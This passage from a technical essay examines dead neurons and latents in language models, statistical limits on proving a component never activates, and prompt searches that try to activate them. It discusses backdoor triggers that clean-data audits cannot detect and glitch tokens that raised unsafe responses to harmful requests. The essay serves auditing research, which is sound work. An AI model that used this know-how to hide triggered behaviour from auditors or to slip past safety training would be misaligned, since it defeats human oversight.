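In models trained with Muon, the researchers found two groups of neurons, one with near-average leverage and one with near-zero leverage. The near-zero group formed early in training and did not recover. When they modified Muon to give every neuron in these matrices an update of equal length, that group disappeared, and the validation loss of a 340-million-parameter model fell from 2.591 to 2.561. The near-zero neurons had apparently been wasted capacity, though equal updates also affect the neurons that were already learning.

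The paper defines a dead component by its gradients and updates throughout training, which someone with only the finished weights cannot check. For two published models trained with Muon, the researchers therefore ran text through the frozen weights and accumulated the gradients that training would have used. In Rnj-1, an 8.3-billion-parameter model, they counted a neuron as dead if it met two conditions:

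- its leverage was below 1% of the average in both of the matrices that feed it;
- its typical activation was below 5% of the layer's median.

About 5,630 of Rnj-1's 524,288 neurons (roughly 1%) met both conditions. Most were in early layers, as in OPT. In Laguna-XS.2, whose first layer is its only ordinary MLP, about 28.5% of that layer's 8,192 neurons were dead. The other layers divide their neurons among many small experts, each with fewer neurons than inputs. Muon gives the neurons in such experts equal updates, and the researchers found no dead neurons in them.

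These neurons are not dead in the strict ReLU sense. The researchers call the check preliminary, partly because a neuron that has finished learning a stable feature can also have small gradients. The activation threshold should exclude many such neurons, but it would miss a neuron whose feature is absent from the test data.

### Neurons silenced by a penalty

Some developers deliberately make neurons inactive, because hardware can skip the calculations for a neuron that outputs zero. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained models with a ReLU gate and added a penalty on the average size of the activations, similar to the sparsity penalty for SAEs. Without the penalty, a 1.5-billion-parameter model had an average of 911 active neurons per token out of 5,632 in each layer. With the penalty at the strength they recommend, it had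 29.

Most of the other neurons were active on different tokens, but over 30% were dead. Cetin and colleagues counted a neuron as dead if it did not activate during a training step of about one million tokens. This sample is a twentieth the size of the one used for OPT, so the figure may include some neurons that activate only on rare patterns. The share of dead neurons passed 30% early in training, after roughly 1,000 steps, and stronger penalties raised it further. A neuron that has learned little by then contributes almost nothing when it activates but still incurs the penalty, and once it stops activating, it no longer receives gradients.

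The model with these dead neurons scored 46.2% on a set of reasoning tasks, almost the same as the 46.4% it scored when trained without the penalty. Cetin and colleagues also tried two ways to prevent the deaths. In one, they mixed a little random noise into the gate weights of dead neurons after every training step. In the other, they trained without the penalty for 5,000 steps and then introduced it gradually.

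| Training with a penalty | Dead neurons | Active neurons per token and layer | Task accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | over 30% | 29 | 46.2% | 2.297 |
| Noise added to dead neurons | almost none | 29 | 46.6% | 2.298 |
| Penalty introduced late | almost none | 108 | 45.9% | 2.293 |

Reviving nearly a third of the neurons left the loss unchanged and raised accuracy by less than half a percentage point. If the dead neurons had meant that the model lacked something important, reviving them should have helped more. But as with resampled latents, this does not show what the neurons could have detected before they were revived.

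### Unused capacity, in most cases

These experiments support the view that many dead neurons in recent models are unused capacity. Muon and the penalty can both produce dead neurons that don't detect any rare pattern, and both act early in training, when a neuron has had little chance to learn one. In Rnj-1, more than 99% of the dead neurons were also the same across four datasets (educational web pages, general web text, code and mathematics). A neuron that specialized in code, for example, should have been dead on the web pages but active on the code.

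The overlap doesn't rule out a neuron that responds to something absent from all four datasets, such as a secret phrase. If 10 of Rnj-1's 5,630 dead neurons served a backdoor, the counts and the overlap would look the same. Showing that most dead neurons are unused therefore wouldn't show that all of them are.

Records from training would be more informative about a single neuron. A neuron must receive substantial updates to learn a trigger, so one that received almost none throughout training probably learned nothing. This inference requires records of the whole process, including any later fine-tuning, and most outsiders have only the finished weights.

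The newer causes, Muon and an activation penalty, also can't explain the dead neurons originally observed in OPT, because Meta trained it with a version of Adam and without an activation penalty. Both interpretations that Voita and colleagues left open are still possible for OPT.

### Glitch tokens

A user may be able to activate a part of a model that training barely used. The best-known examples are glitch tokens, vocabulary entries that make a model behave erratically. Each token has an embedding, the list of numbers that first represents it in the residual stream. Like a dead neuron, an embedding can go almost unused throughout training, although it is neither a neuron nor a latent.

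Glitch tokens arise because developers choose a model's vocabulary before training it, often using different text from the training text. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) explains that a string can be common enough in the first text to get its own token but too rare in the second for the model to learn a useful embedding. "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username, is one such string. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, reported that tokens of this kind disrupted GPT-2 and GPT-3. Many made GPT-3 answer the same prompt differently at settings that should always produce the same answer. Rumbelow and Watkins had noticed the tokens before they knew of any odd behaviour, because the embeddings lay unusually close to the average of all 50,257 in the vocabulary (*SolidGoldMagikarp II*, 2023).

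In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) used this kind of clue to search systematically for under-trained tokens. They scored each token by how closely its embedding weights resembled those of tokens never used in training. They then prompted the model to repeat the most suspicious tokens and confirmed those it could not reproduce. Typically, 0.1–1% of a vocabulary was under-trained. For OLMo, whose training data is public, they also compared the scores with how often each token had occurred in that data.

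The results depend on the model as well as its vocabulary. Land and Bartolo confirmed "SolidGoldMagikarp" as under-trained in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2, although GPT-J uses GPT-2's vocabulary.

Under-trained tokens are different from unreachable ones, which the tokenizer never produces from any text. A researcher can test whether a token is unreachable by converting it to text and back and checking whether the same token returns. No comparably simple test exists for a neuron deep inside a model, because its input depends on everything the earlier layers compute.

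More recent models still have glitch tokens. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, cite reports of them in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. They tested every token in ten open models and counted it as a glitch token if the model failed to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. Each model failed at least one test on between 11.86% and 19.50% of its vocabulary. Counting only failures to repeat the token reduces the range to about 7–10%, still far above Land and Bartolo's figures. Part of the difference is that Land and Bartolo tested only tokens with suspicious weights. Not every failure in the newer study comes from under-training, since Llama-3.1-8B failed on 22,026 tokens and the 70-billion-parameter version, which has the same vocabulary, failed on only 15,878.

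In most cases, the model can handle the text but not the particular token that encodes it. When one model received "fortawesome" as a single token, it described a game about building forts. Adding a space in the middle split the string into ordinary tokens, and the model then correctly described an icon library. Tang and colleagues fixed 85.10% of glitch tokens by replacing each with other tokens that spell exactly the same string.

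Glitch tokens can also weaken a model's safety training. Tang and colleagues inserted them into 1,000 harmful requests for each model, and the models gave unsafe responses to 23.4%. When they split the same strings into other tokens, the rate fell to 6.1%. The effect didn't require anyone to hide a harmful behaviour in the glitch tokens' embeddings, so activating a component could be harmful even if an auditor has established that it is merely under-trained.

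A single dead neuron, if it activated, would probably have a smaller effect than a glitch token. A token's embedding supplies all the initial content of the residual stream at its position, except any positional information, while a neuron adds one column of weights to a stream that many other neurons also write to. A user can also activate an under-trained token by typing it, but there may be no text that activates a given dead neuron.

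## How much does the absence of activations prove?

If a component never activates in a sample, that puts an upper limit on how often it activates. A larger sample lowers the limit but never brings it to zero.

Suppose that a component activates on a fraction $p$ of all tokens, and that a sample contains $n$ independent tokens. The chance that the component stays inactive on every one of them is

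$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}$$

If a component activates on 1 in a million tokens, the chance of seeing no activations in ten million tokens is about 1 in 22,000, so a zero count practically rules that rate out. The chance rises to 90% for a rate of 1 in 100 million, so a zero count would be expected.

### The rule of three

The usual upper limit is the rate at which a zero count would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting $e^{-np}$ to 0.05 gives

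$$p = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a component never activates on n independently sampled tokens, the 95% upper limit on its activation rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For ten million tokens, the limit is 3 in 10 million. A component with a higher rate could still have a zero count, but this would happen in fewer than 5% of samples of that size.

An activation rate of 3 in 10 million tokens is low for a single document, but at that rate a widely used model would produce about 300,000 activations over a trillion tokens. To lower the limit to one expected activation per trillion tokens, researchers would need a sample of three trillion tokens with no activations.

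Drug regulators require the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. Readers can make the same mistake with components, because $3/n$ is an upper limit on the activation rate, not an estimate of it. A component that no text could activate gets the same limit as one that activates once in five million tokens but happened not to activate in the sample.

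### Tokens from the same document

Tokens from one document are not independent. A component that responds to sailing might activate 100 times in an article about a regatta and nowhere else in the sample. A sample of ten million tokens could happen to include no such article, so it provides far fewer than ten million independent chances to see the component activate.

Suppose the sample consists of 10,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each. Applied to documents, the rule of three says that up to 3 in 10,000 could activate the component. If each of those would activate it 100 times, the limit per token is 3 in 100,000, which is a hundred times weaker than before. In general, for a component that activates $k$ times on average in the documents that activate it at all, the limit is

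$$p \le \frac{3k}{n}$$

The original limit holds for a component that activates at most once per document. For other components, $k$ is unknown because nobody has seen them activate. The limit is weaker still if documents resemble one another, as pages from one website do. Researchers can avoid most of the problem by taking one token from each of ten million documents, although the model still has to process the text before each token.

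### Millions of components at once

The 5% error rate applies to one component that researchers picked in advance. If all 33.5 million latents in the largest dictionary of Templeton and colleagues had an activation rate of 3 in 10 million, about 1.7 million of them would count as dead in a sample of ten million tokens. A limit that covers every latent at once has to be higher, at about 2 in a million, which is the result of setting $N(1-p)^n$ to 0.05, where $N$ is the number of latents.

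Roughly 21.8 million latents in that dictionary were dead. If each had a true activation rate of 1 in 100 million tokens, it would have a 9.5% chance of activating in a fresh sample of ten million tokens, so about 2 million of them would activate. If they were all unreachable, none would. The original count of dead latents is the same in both cases, so it can't distinguish between them.

The number of latents that activated exactly once can help to tell the two cases apart. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed the method at Bletchley Park while breaking the German Enigma cipher. Ecologists have a similar problem. In the early 1940s, Alexander Steven Corbet had trapped butterflies in Malaya for two years and wondered how many new species another two years would bring. If many species have turned up only once, many more probably haven't turned up yet.

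For components, the reasoning is as follows. A component with rate $p$ has a chance of $np(1-p)^{n-1}$ of activating exactly once in $n$ tokens. Its chance of staying inactive on all $n$ and then activating on the next is $p(1-p)^n$, which is almost exactly $n$ times smaller. Adding this up over all components gives

$$\text{expected first-time activations on the next token} \approx \frac{f_1}{n}$$

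where $f_1$ is the number of components that activated exactly once. In the original method, this is the probability that the next observation belongs to a new species. Here it is an expected number, because one token can activate many latents.

An extension predicts how many components would activate for the first time in a second sample of the same size:

$$f_1 - f_2 + f_3 - \dots$$

Here $f_2$ is the number of latents that activated exactly twice, and so on. If 21.8 million latents with a rate of 1 in 100 million were dead in the first sample, about 2.18 million others with that rate should have activated once, 109,000 twice and 3,600 three times. The formula then gives 2.07 million new latents, which matches the direct calculation. A researcher who found only a few thousand latents with a single activation could reject the idea that the dead latents typically have a rate of 1 in 100 million.

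The estimate does not identify which dead latents will activate, and it becomes unstable for samples much larger than the first because the later terms of the series grow quickly. A rare latent may also activate 100 times in a single document and nowhere else, which distorts an estimate based on token counts, so it is safer to count documents. The most important limit for an auditor is that the estimate describes the dead latents as a group, so a few that served a backdoor would hardly affect it.

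### Unreachable or only rare?

None of this gives the probability that a particular component is unreachable. For that, one needs Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds before the sample by a factor that depends on how well each hypothesis predicted the zero count:

$$\frac{P(\text{unreachable} \mid \text{no activations})}{P(\text{reachable} \mid \text{no activations})} = \frac{P(\text{unreachable})}{P(\text{reachable})} \times \frac{1}{(1-p)^n}$$

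An unreachable component always has a zero count, so the numerator of the last factor is 1. If a reachable component would activate at a rate of 1 in 100 million, the factor is only 1.1. This raises a 98% probability that the component is unreachable to 98.2%, and a 1% probability to 1.1%.

The table starts from a 50% chance that the component is unreachable and varies the assumption about its rate if it is reachable.

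| Rate if reachable | Chance of no activations in 10 million tokens | Resulting chance that it is unreachable |
|---|---|---|
| any value from 0 to 1, all equally likely | 1 in 10 million | 99.99999% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.005% | 99.995% |
| 1 in 10 million | 37% | 73% |
| from 1 in 100 to 1 in a trillion, each factor of ten equally likely | 47% | 68% |
| 1 in 100 million | 90% | 52% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 99% | just over 50% |

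The first row describes real components poorly, although it looks neutral. It gives a reachable component a 50% chance of activating on more than half of all tokens, while most latents in a sparse dictionary activate on very few. The fourth row is more reasonable, and under it ten million tokens without an activation are only weak evidence that a component is unreachable.

Better evidence has to come from sources other than the activation count, such as the size of a latent's shift or the record of a neuron's updates during training.

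The philosopher Elliott Sober analyzes absence of evidence using the same comparison of likelihoods. Not seeing something is evidence against its existence if one would have been more likely to see it had it existed, and the strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely. If intermediate fossils between two species would rarely form and rarely be found, failing to find one is only weak evidence against a shared ancestor. If the search could not have found the thing at all, as when someone looks for small fish using a net with wide holes, failing to find it is no evidence.

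Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects to a stricter version of this view, which holds that absence counts only when finding evidence is highly expected. Scientists who study the distant past rarely expect to find evidence, yet they still argue from its absence. Brewer defends the practice because it leads them to investigate related assumptions, such as whether the right rocks would have survived. That is a good reason to follow up a zero count by asking what the sample left out, but it doesn't raise the strength of the zero count as evidence above a factor of 1.1.

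### Testing for extreme reliability

Engineers faced the same problem with software long before anyone counted dead latents. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked how one could show that a program meets a requirement such as fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failures per hour, the figure usually quoted for civil aircraft. Suppose that the program has run for $t_0$ hours without failing. With a prior meant to represent complete ignorance, they found that the chance of it running for another $t$ hours without failing is

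$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is 50%. For a 50% chance of a billion failure-free hours, the test would have to last a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without a failure.

The first row of the table leads to almost the same formula. With that assumption about reachable components, and no allowance for unreachable ones, a component silent for ten million tokens has a 50% chance of staying silent for ten million more and about a 1 in 100,000 chance of staying silent for a trillion. The same zero count implied that the component was almost certainly unreachable when the prior allowed for that possibility, so the difference comes entirely from the prior.

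Tokens are much cheaper than flight hours, so researchers can test more than ten million. Ten billion tokens without an activation would lower the upper limit on the activation rate to 3 in 10 billion. But the test has to be about as long as the use it is meant to cover, and a widely used model soon processes more text than anyone tested it on.

Littlewood and Strigini also considered whether other evidence could fill the gap. A good record for the development method gives only limited confidence. If we knew only that ten earlier products had all met the requirement, the chance that the next one does would be 11/12, or about 92%. Combining a good record with a long test gives more confidence than either alone, but they concluded that the improvement is too small to reach the required levels.

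Stress tests are not much help either. They work well for physical structures such as bridges because the risk of collapse rises with the load, so an engineer can test a bridge with more weight than it will ever carry in use. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that software failures usually come from specific, non-obvious combinations of events. A backdoor is an extreme case, since someone picks the combination so that nobody else will come across it.

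### A trigger is not a random draw

Every limit so far concerns the distribution of text that the sample came from. Littlewood and Strigini attach the same condition to software tests, which must be statistically representative of actual use. If the text in use differs from the sample, but no input is more than $K$ times as common as it was there, the component's rate can rise by at most a factor of $K$. The rule of three then becomes

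$$p_{\text{use}} \le \frac{3K}{n}$$

For ordinary changes in how people use a model, $K$ might be 10 or 100, and the limit would still be useful. For someone who knows a trigger, $K$ has no useful upper bound. If the trigger is a string of five tokens picked at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about $3 \times 10^{23}$ possible strings. A trillion random strings would have only about 3 chances in a trillion of including the trigger, but the person who chose it can type it every time.

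By Sober's standard, clean data provides no evidence about whether a dead component serves a backdoor or is unreachable, because in both cases the chance of observing zero activations is 1, however large the sample.

### Estimating rare events without waiting for them

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies low-probability estimation, which means estimating the probability of an event that a sample of ordinary size would almost never contain. The paper covers outputs rather than component activations, but the problems are alike because a particular token must score higher than all others to be the output, much as a pre-activation must exceed a threshold for a component to activate.

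Wu and Hilton used three small transformers with one, two and four layers, and eight artificial kinds of input, such as random hexadecimal characters or random English words. For each model and kind of input, they ran about 4.3 billion samples to find the true probability of each possible output token. They picked 256 tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, and gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model. With that few runs, ordinary sampling nearly always gives an estimate of zero, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 5 in 100,000, which is above the whole range.

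Importance sampling gets around this by drawing inputs from a different distribution, one that favours inputs likely to produce the target token. Each success then counts for less, in proportion to how much more often the new distribution produces that input:

$$P(\text{event}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbb{1}[\text{event}]\right]$$

Here $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the probabilities of an input under the original and the new distribution. If an input is a million times more common under $q$ than under $p$, each time it produces the event counts as one millionth of an occurrence. The method is unbiased, but at least one sampled input has to produce the event.

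The alternative, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), needs no such input. It records the model's final activations on ordinary inputs and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. Combining every first part with every second part turns 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and QLD counts how many of these would produce the target token. This works if the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent.

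Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by QLD, and both did better than ordinary sampling. However, Wu and Hilton first adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an auditor would not have. They did this partly because their error measure is undefined for an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison on the same models and inputs without this adjustment. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no successful input and returned zero. QLD avoided zeros but gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest tokens.

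Parulekar and Liu's own method divides a rare event into a chain of more common ones. It starts with a population of activations, keeps those that come closest to producing the target token, copies them with small random changes, and repeats with a stricter threshold. Nine steps that each keep one in ten would give an estimate of 1 in a billion. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the method beat QLD on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. When underestimates counted for much more, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate. An auditor who fears a hidden behaviour would probably prefer an overestimate to an underestimate.

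Parulekar and Liu draw activations from a distribution that they fit to real ones, and some of the results may be vectors that no text could produce. Such a method could therefore give a dead latent a positive probability of activating even if no text could activate it.

### Forecasting from near misses

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from queries that came close to causing a behaviour. Even a query that a model normally refuses has some small probability $p$ of getting a harmful answer. They convert $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for high scores, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above $\psi$ falls linearly as $\psi$ rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to predict the score of the worst query in a much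 larger set.

In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, a forecasting method used as few as 100 queries to predict the worst of up to 90,000. Its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time.

The pre-activation of a dead ReLU neuron could be used in the same way as the score. If the neuron's highest pre-activation keeps rising towards zero as the sample grows, the neuron probably activates on something rarer, but if it levels off far below zero, the neuron may be impossible to activate. This would work only for components that some inputs nearly activate. A neuron trained to respond to one exact phrase may come no closer to activating on ordinary text than a neuron that nothing can activate.

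Jones and colleagues also assume that the test queries and the later ones come from the same distribution, and they did not study attackers who adapt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show that the choice of queries can matter greatly even without an attacker. They estimated the probability of a harmful answer by importance sampling, drawing answers from a version of the model altered to be less safe. This needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the original model repeatedly. They then had another model reword each query 25 times without trying to trick anyone. For one question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B rose from zero with the original wording to 14% with the most harmful rewording.

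Wu and Hilton suggest dealing with changes in the input distribution by choosing one wide enough to give every input the model might meet in use at least some probability. An estimate above zero would then mean that some input causes the behaviour. But the probability could be extremely small. The five-token trigger would have a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-24}$ among random five-token strings, while the rarest events in their experiments had a probability of $10^{-9}$. An error too small to matter at $10^{-9}$ could easily be larger than the trigger's probability.

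Searching for an input that activates a component is unlikely to succeed if such inputs are very rare. Wu and Hilton use a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input, to show that we can sometimes estimate how often such inputs occur without finding one. Finding an input that gives a chosen output is infeasible, but we can estimate how often that output occurs by treating the outputs as random. Treating a model's weights as random, though, would ignore any backdoor an attacker had put in them.

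Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, have taken this approach furthest. Without running any inputs, they calculate how the weights transform the distribution of activations from layer to layer, tracking averages, correlations and departures from a bell curve. In one test, they estimated how often a unit in a network with four hidden layers exceeds a fixed threshold. Ordinary sampling could run 5,695 inputs with the same amount of computation. With that many inputs, sampling is less accurate than guessing zero for events rarer than about 1 in 5,700. Their method had a typical error below 30% for events a hundred times rarer.

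However, the networks had random weights, and the inputs followed a bell curve. Doing the same for trained networks is an open problem. Wu and colleagues expect this to require the record of training or, if an adversary designed the network, access to the process used to choose its weights.

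## Can a dead component be made to activate?

To find out whether a dead latent could have activated with its existing weights, researchers have to look for a text that activates it. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues began their search with the effect the latent would have on the model's output (*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*).

### Guessing the input from the output

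Gur-Arieh and colleagues interpreted a latent's decoder column $d_i$ in two ways. VocabProj uses $W_U$, the matrix with which the model converts its final residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(d_i)$$

If later layers left the latent's direction unchanged, the latent would most promote the tokens with the highest scores in $w$ and most suppress those with the lowest. Computing these scores takes one matrix multiplication and requires no input text.

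TokenChange runs the model, so it includes the effect of the later layers. It records every token's score over 32 random passages, runs the passages again with the latent's activation fixed at a high value, and lists the tokens whose average scores changed most. A language model then summarizes the tokens from either method in a short description, such as "gaming, focusing on players, gameplay, and game mechanics".

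For each dead latent, the team prepared 1,600 prompts. Of these, 150 were sentences generated with Google's Gemini to fit the descriptions. The other 1,450 were random combinations of 1 to 32 of the listed tokens, each placed after the start token, which the model receives at the beginning of a text.

One attempt to make dead components activate used 1,850 latents from SAEs for Gemma-2 2B, half trained on the outputs of MLP layers and half on the residual stream. All were dead according to Neuronpedia, a public database of latents and the texts that activate them. Neuronpedia's sample was 25,000 sequences of 128 tokens, or 3.2 million tokens, about a third of the conventional ten million. By the rule of three, the upper limit on such a latent's activation rate is just under 1 in a million tokens.

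A latent counted as revived if any prompt activated it, however weakly.

| SAE trained on | Latents revived | Reported share | Number tested, if the share is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP outputs | 85 | 9.1% | about 934 |
| Residual stream | 491 | 62% | about 792 |
| Both | 576 | not reported | about 1,726 |

The reported shares don't fit a sample of 1,850. With 925 latents of each type, 491 revivals would be 53%, not 62%, and the numbers in the last column add up to about 124 fewer than 1,850. The paper's appendix does not explain the difference. It has little effect on the overall revival rate, since 576 revivals are 31% of 1,850 latents and 33% of 1,726.

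The prompts that revived these latents must have contained something that the latents respond to and that Neuronpedia's sample lacked. Luck does not explain the revivals, because all 1,600 prompts together contain roughly 12,000 tokens, and a latent that activates on one in a million tokens would have only about a 1% chance of activating on that much ordinary text.

The gaming description belongs to a revived latent in layer 23. The prompt that activated it was about player agency and branching narratives. When the researchers amplified the latent and had the model continue from the word "We", the model wrote about a group of players looking for new friends to play with. This latent's input and its effect on the output both concern games.

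### What a revival shows

A single activation refutes the claim that a latent is unreachable, but it does not show that the latent represents the subject of the prompt. Of the 576 revivals, 423 (73%) needed just the start token and one other token, and only 70 (12%) came from one of Gemini's sentences.

The first tokens of a text have almost no context, so a language model's activations there are unusual. Voita and colleagues found neurons in OPT that activate only at the beginning of a text. If a latent activates when the input is the start token followed by "game", it may be responding to the word or to the unusual activations at that position. Neuronpedia's 25,000 sequences contain at most 25,000 tokens in second position, and Gemma-2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000, so most tokens never appeared there. A latent that responds to a particular token only in that position could easily have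 been missed, even if it represents no rare concept.

Researchers could test whether a latent responds to the word or to its position by moving the token to the middle of a paragraph and by putting unrelated tokens after the start token. A latent that responds to the word should activate in the first test, and one that responds to the position should activate in the second. Gur-Arieh and colleagues do not report this comparison, so it is unclear how many of the 423 latents respond to a concept.

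Testing whether a revived latent is specific to one subject also requires varying the wording of the test sentences. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, recorded which latents were active on a noun in sentences such as "This is a shovel", then added adjectives. Some of those latents switched off, even though a yellow shovel is still a shovel. A revived latent could likewise activate on one sentence but not on another with nearly the same meaning. Before naming it, researchers should check that it activates on many texts about the supposed subject and on few others.

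The latent must also have a causal effect on the output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested descriptions of latents by amplifying a latent, letting the model generate text, and asking a second language model which of three sets of text matched the description. The other two sets came from amplifying other latents, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. For ordinary residual-stream latents in Gemma-2, descriptions from VocabProj passed 56.5% of the time. They report that revived latents often pass too, but give no rate. Passing is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the description was itself derived from the latent's output side. A match between the output and the texts that activate the latent would be more informative.

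The last requirement is the comparison with random directions, because the describing model is instructed to ignore noise and find a cohesive theme, and it might well find one in the top 50 tokens for a random vector. For a fair comparison, random encoder directions would need thresholds like those of the dead latents and the same 1,600 prompts.

The low revival rate in MLP layers does not show that most of those latents are unreachable, because the method assumes that a latent responds to roughly the same subject it promotes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the input and output descriptions of 100 live latents for which both descriptions had held up. In 41 cases the two were similar, and in 23 the output description was a more general version of the input one. In another 23 they differed but made sense together. For example, one latent activated on references to political events and promoted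 words for weeks and months. The last 13 had no clear relation. For about a third of latents, then, prompts built from the output tokens would probably not contain what activates them. Output descriptions also performed worse for MLP latents than for residual-stream latents, even when the latents were alive.

### Searching with gradients

Instead of guessing a subject, a researcher can search directly for a prompt that activates a chosen component. With image models, researchers do this by adjusting the pixels of an image little by little, a technique known as dreaming. Text is harder because there is nothing between one token and the next. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, maximized

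$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i}\log p(t_{i+1}\mid t_1,\dots,t_i)$$

where $t$ is a prompt of $n$ tokens, $f(t)$ is the component's activation, and $p$ is the probability that the model gives to each token after the ones before it. The second term rewards fluent text, and $\lambda$ sets how much fluency counts.

The search starts with eight random prompts of 12 tokens, each with its own value of $\lambda$. In every round, the algorithm uses gradients to estimate roughly how much each replacement token would raise the objective at each position. It keeps the 512 most promising tokens per position, makes 32 variants of each prompt, each with one token changed, and runs all 256 variants through the model. The best prompt for each value of $\lambda$ goes on to the next round, and the search ends after 300 rounds.

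Text from a dataset would have shown that one neuron in the model Pythia-12B responds to "for example" and "i.e.". The search also found that it responds to the misspelling "exmaple" and to unlikely combinations such as "i.e. for example".

For a dead ReLU neuron, $f$ has to be the pre-activation, because the activation is zero for every nearby prompt and gives no gradient. A good starting prompt would also help. *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection* (2026) describes a training method that finds, for each dead latent, the input in the current batch with the highest pre-activation, then retrains the latent on that input. A prompt search could start from the same input without changing the weights. In a TopK SAE, the search would have to raise the latent's pre-activation relative to those of the other latents.

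Failing to find an input that activates a component is weak evidence that none exists. When Thompson and colleagues ran their search 60 times on the "example" neuron from different random starts, the highest activation found in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Among reasonably fluent prompts, it ranged from 0 to 8.6. Example-related phrases account for most of the neuron's activations only above 5, so someone who ran the search once could have missed what the neuron does.

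The search gets stuck because it changes one token at a time, and some improvements require changing several at once. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson et al., 2025) tests two remedies. In one, GPT-4o periodically proposes new prompts based on the current candidates, and in the other, a second language model rewrites the text around the tokens that contribute most to the activation. On 205 SAE latents, both variants beat the original search more often than they lost to it. Even the original search found a stronger activation than the best example from a training corpus for 95.1% of latents.

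However, Graham and colleagues left out latents that activate on fewer than 0.001% of tokens, so their results may not apply to dead latents. They also tried to recover passwords from models fine-tuned to misbehave when the password appears. The original search found a one-token password in 5.1% of cases and never found a two- or three-token password. Finding half of a password gives the search no signal if the model responds only to the whole password.

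A failed search for a prompt that activates a component is stronger evidence that no such prompt exists if the search usually succeeds on reachable components, meaning those that some prompt can activate. If the search succeeds on a fraction $s$ of reachable components, a failure multiplies the odds that a component is unreachable by $1/(1-s)$. This factor is 20 when $s$ is 95%, but only 1.05 when $s$ is 5.1%, which is hardly better than looking at more clean data. The relevant $s$ is the success rate on components similar to the dead one, and it may be close to zero for a neuron that responds only to an exact phrase.

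### Setting the activation by hand

Steering avoids the search by setting a component's activation directly. For a latent, this means adding its decoder column, multiplied by a chosen value, to the residual stream while the model runs, as TokenChange does.

Adding a component's output direction to the residual stream by hand shows what that direction would do if it were active. It cannot show that the component can become active, because it bypasses the weights and bias that determine when the component activates. For example, lowering a ReLU neuron's bias by a million does not change the effect of adding its output column by hand. Philosophers have debated whether successfully manipulating a thing is a reason to believe it is real, but even if it is, the component might still be unable to activate.

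Researchers can use a live latent's highest activation in the data as a guide to how strongly to steer, but a dead latent has no such value. Gur-Arieh and colleagues instead adjusted the strength until the model's next-token probabilities had moved by a fixed amount. At higher strengths, a latent for purchasing made the model keep repeating "purchase", which reveals little about the latent's normal role. Fixing the size of the change also makes the comparison with random directions fairer, since no direction then stands out merely because the researcher steered more strongly along it.

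Steering a model along a random direction sometimes changes its output. *Angular Steering* (2025), which steers by rotating activations within a plane, reports little or no effect in five of six models when two random directions defined the plane. But in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction lowered a measure of social events in a model's stories by 6.58 percentage points at one strength and 7.81 at a higher one. The direction chosen to affect social events had a much larger effect, raising the measure by 23.70 points relative to the random direction at the lower strength. An effect of 5 or 10 points from a dead latent would therefore mean little unless it were compared with the effects of several random directions, since one is too few to show how much such effects vary.

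Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved that steering usually produces internal states that no prompt can produce. A vocabulary has finitely many tokens, so prompts can produce only a countable set of states, scattered in a continuous space. Adding a steering vector to one of these states almost surely gives a state outside the set. The proof covers random vectors and vectors computed in the usual way from two sets of prompts, but it requires a smooth activation function such as GELU. In tests on three small models, an algorithm that recovers prompts from normal activations failed on steered ones at the first token.

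The theorem does not imply that a dead latent is unreachable. It concerns exact matches, and Mishra and colleagues leave open how close a prompt can come. A ReLU latent is active wherever its pre-activation is positive, which is everywhere on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. To activate it, a prompt needs to reach some point on that side, not the exact point that the researcher chose. The theorem would apply equally to a live latent that a researcher had steered to an arbitrary value.

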